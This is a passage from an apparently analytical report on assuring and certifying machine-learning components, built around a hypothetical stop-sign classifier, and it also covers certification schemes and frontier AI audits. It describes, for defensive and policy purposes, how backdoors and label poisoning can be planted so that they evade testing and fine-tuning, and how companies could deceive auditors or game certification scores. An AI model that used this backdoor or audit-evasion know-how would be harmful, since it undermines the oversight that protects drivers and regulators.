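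The practical danger for the camera also depends on how the attacker delivers the input. A signature hidden in exact pixel values would be unlikely to survive a photograph of a real sign, though the paper suggests using error-correcting codes, which tolerate some noise, to make the backdoor less fragile. An attacker who could alter the digital images inside the car would not have this problem.

Fine-tuning may not help either. The paper also proves that anyone can convert a neural network into one of similar size that gives the same answers but does not change under gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting parameters. An engineer should notice that such a model learns nothing from the new pictures.

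### How far poisoned labels can hide a trigger

An attacker who can only poison the labels has less power than one who does the training. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who influence training only through the labels of poisoned examples, as when a bribed annotator labels stop signs that have yellow squares on them as "speed limit". The paper's result concerns the rule the model uses to decide whether an input contains the trigger.

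Suppose a training program can learn this rule from an attacker's 250 suitably labelled examples, some with the trigger and some without. Anyone else with 250 such examples can run the same program and obtain a model that follows the rule and recognises new triggers. If the rule were too hard for any efficient program to learn from examples, the attacker's training run would fail too. Kaneko also tested four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and found no backdoor that worked for the attacker but was out of the defender's reach.

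This result mainly helps investigators. If the supplier discovers the poisoned pictures after an incident, it can work out which signs set off the backdoor, even when the trigger is a more complicated pattern than a yellow square. An auditor who has never seen a trigger has no labelled examples to start from, and Kaneko states that reconstructing a trigger rule is different from detecting a backdoor. The result also does not cover attackers who optimise the poisoned pictures or write directly to the model's parameters.

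### Backdoors in hand-written code

A defender of process certificates could object that none of this is specific to machine learning. A dishonest programmer can put the same signature check into a hand-written program, and testers who only see inputs and outputs will never trigger it. Even an honest review of the source code would have missed the malicious code in the SolarWinds attack. Yet customers still buy conventional software from companies with an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate.

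As the objection says, a process audit does not rule out a deliberate backdoor in either conventional software or a machine-learning component. But a reviewer of source code can ask why a program that reads road signs contains a signature check, and the programmer has to give an answer. A reviewer cannot ask a comparable question about one of a model's million parameters. This advantage of conventional software is limited, because programmers can disguise malicious code and many customers never see the source. A car maker that accepts conventional software on a certificate alone is already taking much the same risk as it would with a machine-learning component.

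Goldwasser and colleagues also describe a use for process evidence that product tests cannot replace. In the attack that is hardest to detect, the attacker tampers only with the random numbers used in training. To prevent this, the client could supply the numbers, or several organisations could generate them together so that no single one controls the result. The company would then have to prove that it ran the agreed training program with those numbers. An auditor could check from records that this arrangement was in place, but could not detect its absence by examining the finished model. The proof would take much more computation than the training itself. The arrangement also suits only clients that know exactly which program they want to run, whereas many hire an outside company for its expertise.

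### Limiting what the classifier can do

The car maker can also avoid relying on a claim about the classifier. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) think that shifting attention from "safe use of AI" to "safe AI" is a mistake. In an earlier paper, they recommend guarding a learned component with conventionally engineered ones. These guards can have complete specifications, so the argument from a good process to a good product is stronger for them than for the classifier.

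A short hand-written program between the classifier and the brakes could limit deceleration to 3 metres per second squared whenever the classifier's output is the only reason to brake. A car travelling at 50 km/h would then take more than four and a half seconds to stop for a falsely detected stop sign, which gives an attentive driver behind it time to react. Engineers can test this rule thoroughly because the limit holds whether the error comes from a sticker, a backdoor or an ordinary misclassification.

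A missed stop sign is harder to guard against, because the program needs another source of information about the sign. If it uses a map, the car maker might argue that the camera misses one sign in 1,000 and the map lacks one in 1,000, so the car will miss only one in a million. This assumes that the camera and map fail independently. Butler and Finelli criticise the same assumption about separately written versions of a program, which they say experiments cannot justify at very low failure rates. An attacker can also choose a temporary sign at roadworks, where the map is already wrong, so that the car is only as reliable as the classifier is on the attacker's picture.

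The guard also has to be separate in practice. If one stolen password gives access to the classifier, the map and the braking program, the attacker can change all three.

### Writing the argument as an assurance case

An assurance case makes the steps from evidence to conclusion explicit. Kapusta and colleagues define it as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that shows that a claim is true. *Disruptive Innovations and Disruptive Assurance* (Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues, 2019) lists the development process as a possible source of evidence, along with the design, prior experience, testing and formal analysis. A process certificate can therefore be part of an assurance case, but the car maker has to say which step it supports.

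Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, want each step in the argument to be deductive, meaning that the conclusion must be true if the supporting claims are. Suppose the car maker claims that a stranger who adds pictures to a public collection cannot make the car pass a stop sign without warning the driver. It could divide the argument according to whether the sign is on the map:

| Supporting claim | Evidence | What could make it false |
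|---|---|---|
| If the map has a stop sign and the classifier does not report it, the car warns the driver | Code review and tests of the comparison program | A bug, or an intruder who changes the map |
| Every picture from the public collection went through the filter | Hashes, access tests and an audit of the training team | A dishonest employee with permission to change the data |
| The filter leaves too few poisoned pictures to plant a backdoor | Tests with known attacks and different amounts of poison | An attack unlike those in the tests |
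| Without a backdoor, the classifier does not miss a stop sign that is absent from the map | None that would be sufficient | Any ordinary error |

The first claim covers signs on the map and doesn't depend on the certificate. The other three are needed for signs missing from the map, and the last of them is plainly false as it stands. The car maker must either accept a stated error rate for temporary signs or turn the function off at roadworks. Nobody would discover this from a list of valid certificates. The training team's certificate supports only the second claim.

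*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) proposes modular assurance cases, in which a manufacturer builds its argument on those of its suppliers. It also uses these cases to identify assumptions about the setting. In the earlier chain of certificates, the seller of the pictures was certified only for its download platform. If the car maker needed to claim that nobody altered the labels before the seller hashed them, the seller's case would have to support that claim or leave a visible gap.

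An assurance case is still only as good as its authors' reasoning. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, says that the expensive analyses behind claims of very improbable accidents are "so often wrong", and not because of human wickedness. Suppose a case concludes that an accident has a probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour, but there is a 1% chance that the argument contains a serious mistake, in which event the true figure is 10⁻⁴. The overall probability is then about

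0.01 × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁶

This is a thousand times the 10⁻⁹ given in the case, and almost all of it comes from doubt about the argument. More evidence for the 10⁻⁹ would hardly reduce it, so the car maker would do better to pay an outsider to look for mistakes in the argument.

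## Schemes that add model tests and repeated checks

An outsider checking the car maker's argument for mistakes will want evidence about the classifier itself, which an ISO/IEC 27001 audit need not provide. Some voluntary schemes combine an audit of a company's procedures with requirements to test or analyse its AI systems. In Germany, BSI's *AI Cloud Service Compliance Criteria Catalogue (AIC4)* (2021) sets criteria for cloud services that use machine learning. HITRUST, an American certification company, certifies the security of AI systems already in use. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Security, Trust, Assurance & Risk (STAR) Program* describes STAR for AI, in which companies answer a questionnaire about their AI services and can add an independent audit.

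Suppose the camera supplier also runs its classifier as a cloud service that sorts pictures for the road authority. The supplier can then apply to all three schemes.

| Scheme | Who examines what | How often | What counts as failure | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIC4 | An independent auditor examines the provider's controls, from development to operation | BSI advises customers to ask for reports regularly, for example yearly | There is no certificate to fail; customers judge the report | The report, if the provider supplies it |
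| HITRUST | The company tests its system, an outside assessor checks up to 44 requirements, and HITRUST reviews a sample | The certificate lasts one or two years, and the longer one includes a check after a year | An average score below 83 (one-year version) or 62 (two-year version) | Reports and letters that the company can share |
| STAR for AI | The company answers a questionnaire; at Level 2 an auditor also examines it under an ISO standard or SOC 2 | Yearly visits if Level 2 rests on an ISO certificate | At Level 2, failing the audit or the automated scoring of the questionnaire | Level, badges and submitted documents, in a public registry |

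HITRUST's scores and periods in the table apply to companies that add the AI certificate to one of its general security certificates. According to HITRUST's *AI Trust Requires More Than AI Ambition*, companies can now also get the AI certificate on its own. The STAR registry can also display certificates under AIUC-1, a separate body's assurance standard for the safety, security and reliability of AI systems.

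### Who tests the model

HITRUST requires the supplier to test the system's security at least once a year, and before deploying a new model or new or significantly modified infrastructure. The supplier must consider attacks specific to AI, such as poisoning, in these tests. The tests could include red teaming, in which specialists try to make the system fail as an attacker would. HITRUST suggests that the outside assessor examine a sample of the test reports and check what the supplier did about the results. It does not ask the assessor to attack the classifier, and it sets no limit on how often an attack may succeed.

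AIC4 requires a provider to consider AI-specific attacks in its risk management, analyse what could happen if its model is not robust, and take measures to improve the model's robustness. The audit report should describe to customers what kind of robustness the service has, how far the provider ensures it, and what its limits are. BSI's *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services* states that it is an open question how far robustness can be audited.

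STAR for AI also relies heavily on procedures. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* tell auditors to look for procedures for auditing models and to check whether technical audits such as red teaming are formalised. An auditor could do both without running the classifier.

An outsider therefore mostly confirms that the supplier tested its own model. That check is still useful, because under ISO/IEC 42001 a company can choose test criteria that include no attacks. But the road authority would get stronger evidence from a laboratory that chose the attacks and ran them itself, as in the template proposed for SESIP.

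HITRUST certifies only systems in use, not software that has been built but not installed, and it does not certify companies that only supply datasets. Neither the seller of the road-sign pictures nor its annotation firm could get the certificate for that work. However, a company can reuse its AI provider's assessment results fully for four of the 44 requirements and partly for 21. HITRUST states for each requirement whether the company can rely on its provider, which is more careful than filing a supplier's certificate without reading it.

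### Scores and badges

HITRUST applies its pass mark to an average score, so strong results on some requirements can make up for failures on others. A company with a predictive model such as the classifier is scored on 40 AI requirements if both its training data and its model are confidential. If it scores 100 on 34 of them and zero on the other six, its average is 85, above the 83 required for the one-year version. The six could include cleaning the training data and testing the model against attacks. The company might have to plan corrections, but the average alone would not prevent certification. The road authority should therefore ask for the individual scores.

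According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2* (2025), a company in STAR for AI may answer yes for a control with minor gaps if it documents the gaps and sets a date for fixing them. A program called Valid-AI-ted scores the answers. Security Today's *Cloud Security Alliance Brings AI-Assisted Auditing to Cloud Computing* (2025) reports that the version for ordinary cloud services sends scores privately to the company. Members of the alliance could resubmit without limit, and other companies up to ten times. Resubmission lets a company fix the problems the program found, but a company could also raise its score by writing better answers without changing its controls.

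Companies with Level 2 may also have had rather different audits, depending on their route to it. The Cloud Security Alliance (2025) launched Level 2 in November 2025 for companies with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and Microsoft and Zendesk were the first to achieve it. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* now also includes a route based on ISO/IEC 27001 alone.

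AIC4 has no certificate that a company could advertise, so customers have to read the report. BSI does not choose the auditors or review their reports, and it warns that having a report does not show that a service is robust enough for a particular use. BSI has decided not to update the 2021 criteria while international work on test methods continues. In April 2026 it did publish a new edition of C5, the general cloud catalogue that AIC4 extends (Digital Policy Alert, *Federal Office for Information Security published Cloud Computing Compliance Criteria Catalogue (C5):2026*, 2026).

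HITRUST advertises that 99.62% of its certified environments had no breach. Like other figures about certified companies, this one may reflect which companies apply for certification. It may also leave out poisoning that involved no break-in.

### Four levels of assurance for frontier AI

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose more demanding audits for developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Auditors would examine the company's security practices and decisions as well as its models, using information that the public cannot see. They would also choose their own measures and criteria instead of only checking the company's. The paper describes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ in how much the auditors can see and how much they have to take on trust:

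| Level | Access and evidence | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Auditors depend heavily on information from the company and mainly assess a particular system | The best current practice; proposed as a starting point for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Auditors see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and assess risks across the company | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
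| AAL-3 | Auditors take fewer assumptions for granted and examine the company's systems and processes more fully | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Auditors have enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

An AAL-1 audit therefore cannot rule out that the company deceived the auditors about something important. For example, if the camera supplier ran ten attack tests and handed over only the nine best results, an auditor relying on those files might not discover the tenth. The auditor might also test one classifier correctly without learning that the cameras use a version trained by another team. A mainly system-level audit can also miss risks elsewhere in the company, such as a training server with weak passwords.

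More access would help with both examples, because an auditor could compare the test reports with the logs of the computers that ran the tests, or interview the engineers separately. But a company determined to deceive the auditor could alter the logs too, which helps explain why nobody can yet carry out an AAL-4 audit.

The proposal by Brundage and colleagues also warns against "abstraction errors", in which an auditor evaluates one component and draws a conclusion about the whole system or company. A good attack-test result for the classifier does not show that the company protects its training data. Likewise, certifying the company's processes does not establish that the classifier can resist attacks.

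### Connecting an audit finding to part of the system

A nonconformity under ISO/IEC 42001 refers to a clause of the standard. CEDAR-42001, the method that rates the practices behind an audit verdict, also links it to the part of the system it might affect. Surve and colleagues divided the standard's requirements into 159 audit questions. In the method's first stage, 26 rules turn the assessor's answers into ordinary verdicts such as "conforms" or "minor nonconformity". In the second, the assessor assigns each finding to governance or to one of seven layers of the physical system, which include sensing, communication, decision-making and human supervision.

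Suppose the camera supplier keeps good records of its attack tests but nobody compares results from month to month. The auditor might decide that the supplier conforms because it has run tests and kept records. With CEDAR-42001, the assessor would assign the finding to the sensing layer and rate the practice from 0 to 4 on five scales. The practice might score 4 for traceability but only 1 for monitoring. If the next maturity level requires a high monitoring score, the method identifies monitoring as the constraint. It also sets a higher target for practices that people's safety depends on, then produces recommendations, such as improving the monitoring or ordering a technical test of that layer.

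Surve and colleagues tried the method on the invented vehicle operator and, retrospectively, on the documented record of the Cruise accident. Neither test was a live audit. The Cruise record already described what had gone wrong, so that test shows only that the method can organise known problems. It does not show that an auditor would have found them beforehand. The program always gives the same output for the same ratings, but two assessors might rate the same evidence differently, as Anna and Ben did in their threat analysis. The method helps a company decide which part to test next, though it does not estimate how easily an attacker could exploit a weakness.

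### A classifier retrained two months after its audit

Suppose the supplier's audit ends in March 2027, and in May the supplier retrains the classifier on 20,000 new pictures. If 250 of those pictures are poisoned, the audit could not have found them, because they did not exist yet.

| Arrangement | What the retraining triggers | When an outsider next looks |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001 or 42001 certificate | Usually nothing, if the procedures stay the same | At the surveillance visit, up to ten months later |
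| HITRUST certificate | New threat analysis and security tests by the supplier, if the classifier counts as a new model | At the next assessment or one-year check |
| EU AI Act, high-risk system | A new conformity assessment, but only if the modification is substantial | When that assessment takes place, or at a periodic audit if a notified body is involved |
| Audit proposed by Brundage and colleagues | A review, if the retraining is a major change | Soon after the change |

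Under HITRUST's rules, when a supplier must test depends largely on what it counts as a "new model". If the supplier gives every retrained classifier a new version number and treats it as a new model, it must test the May version before deployment. If the supplier regards retraining as routine maintenance, it could wait for the yearly test. An assessor should therefore ask for the supplier's definition before looking at the test reports.

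Other events matter more to the validity of a HITRUST certificate. HITRUST's letter on a two-year IBM certificate says it may investigate if the company has a data breach that it must report by law, or significantly changes its policies, practices or controls. Retraining a model under the same controls would not obviously count as either. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* are broader and recommend an assessment at least annually and after significant changes, but someone must still decide whether 20,000 pictures count as a significant change.

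Under the AI Act's exception for planned changes, the supplier could release the May classifier without another conformity assessment if the first assessment had included a plan for monthly retraining. The plan could, for example, require the same architecture, the same approved sources of pictures and a 10% limit on successful attacks. This is sensible for routine updates, since a new assessment every month could discourage the supplier from fixing errors. But the plan's tests must then catch the problems that a new assessment would have caught. If they contain only ordinary pictures, a classifier with a backdoor will probably pass them every month.

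A good plan would also name the changes it does not cover. The supplier might require an outside review if it adds a new public collection, changes its annotation firm or starts from another downloaded model, because each gives an attacker a new way to tamper with the model. It might also require one if the classifier's error rate under attack rises from 8% to 20%, even if no procedure had changed. The car maker would separately have to notify the approval authority if the retraining affected the vehicle's cybersecurity performance.

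A problem can stay in use for months if nobody tests for it until the yearly visit. Suppose the supplier retrains on the first day of every month from April to the following March, and on 1 March an auditor runs a test that detects the problem. If the problem is equally likely to enter at any of the 12 retrainings and then remains, it will have been in use for five and a half months on average when the auditor finds it. Running the same test before each release would catch it before it reached a car.

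Brundage and colleagues recommend matching the frequency of checks to how quickly things change. Auditors would examine governance periodically, review major releases and serious incidents when they happen, and monitor fast-changing parts automatically. They would also state the assumptions behind each conclusion, and the conclusion would lapse if a key assumption stopped being true. For the supplier, the report might state that its conclusion applies only to a classifier with a particular hash. After the May retraining, the road authority could see that the report no longer covered the classifier it was using.

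### Vulnerabilities disclosed after certification

Product certificates also become outdated. A research team at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic matched publicly known vulnerabilities to certified products. In the interview *Security certification is a snapshot, and buyers read too much into it* (Zorz, 2026), the researcher Mariia Bakhtina says that roughly six in ten of these vulnerabilities were disclosed after the product's certification date. The figure comes from a 2024 analysis and excludes smartcards.

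The interview concerns certificates under the Common Criteria and FIPS 140, an American standard for cryptographic modules (the hardware or software that does the encryption). Researchers can match a published vulnerability to one of these certificates because the certificate names a product, but they usually can't do this with an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, which names an organisation and a scope. The finding therefore doesn't directly measure how often certified companies suffer attacks or produce insecure models.

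The 60% figure counts vulnerabilities, and one product may account for many of them and another for none, so the share of certified products that later had a vulnerability may differ from 60%. The figure also doesn't show that the evaluators did poor work. If a product was on sale for four years before certification and six years after, and people found vulnerabilities at a constant rate, they would find 60% of them after certification even if certification had no effect. To judge the evaluators, a researcher would need to know which flaws were already in the evaluated version and which of those a competent laboratory should have found.

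The finding supports the more modest conclusion that buyers should not treat an old certificate as current information about a product's flaws. Bakhtina describes the certification document as a snapshot that omits later discoveries and changes. The classifier's certificate can go out of date when the supplier replaces the model or when somebody invents a new attack on the existing one. A rule that requires tests only after retraining would miss new attacks, so the supplier should also repeat its tests when researchers publish a relevant attack.

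Searching for published vulnerabilities will also help less with a learned component. Many customers use the same version of a popular encryption library, and any of them may report a flaw in it. If only the supplier uses a classifier, a backdoor in it may never appear in a public database.

### Cost, confidentiality and independence

The cost of repeated tests will be hardest on small suppliers, but it depends on the kind of test. Suppose, using invented prices, that rerunning an attack program costs €500 in computing and staff time, while a team of specialists charges €15,000 to attack one version. For 12 retrainings a year, the program would cost €6,000 and the specialists €180,000. A similar gap in real prices would justify running the program for every version and hiring the specialists once a year or after a major change.

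The cheaper tests also provide less evidence about some threats. Running the same attack program every month should show whether the classifier has become easier to fool with small pixel changes, but it is unlikely to reveal a backdoor with an unknown trigger. If the supplier is mainly worried about poisoning, it may do better to spend its money on checks of each new source of pictures and of the controls on labelling.

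Confidentiality is a reasonable concern, because attack tests often need the model's parameters and a leak would help real attackers. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing sensitive information to only some members of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. The camera supplier could let the testers run their program on the supplier's computers, so the parameters never leave the building. Someone who buys a camera may be able to extract the classifier anyway, so hiding the parameters from auditors would protect the supplier less than it would protect a developer who keeps its model on its own servers.

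The test results can be sensitive too. A picture of the sticker that fooled the classifier would help an attacker. The road authority needs only the version, the kinds of attack, the permitted changes, the success rate and the date, which the supplier could provide without publishing the sticker. Brundage and colleagues similarly propose publishing a summary and giving the full report to the company's directors and sometimes to regulators.

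Auditor independence is harder to secure, because an auditor with more access still has an interest in being hired again. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial relationships, work under standard terms that make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient auditor, and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also call for a separate body to supervise auditors and for research into other ways of paying them. Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI systems and could gain from more demand for audits.

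HITRUST reviews a sample of each assessment, which adds a second check on the outside assessor. AIC4 has no such check because BSI never sees the reports. If the reviewer asked for the underlying evidence, the review might catch the kind of misconduct alleged in the Delve case, such as conclusions written before the tests. But HITRUST earns money from certification, so it too has commercial interests.

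A test can also be designed to depend less on the auditor's goodwill. The supplier could give the auditor the hash of the classifier it intends to release. The auditor would then choose 2,000 photographs that the supplier had not seen, run an agreed set of attacks on the file with that hash, and keep the complete log. A second laboratory could repeat the test from the log and should get nearly the same result. The supplier could still tune its classifier to the agreed attacks, but it could not choose the easiest photographs, and replacing the classifier after a bad result would change the hash.
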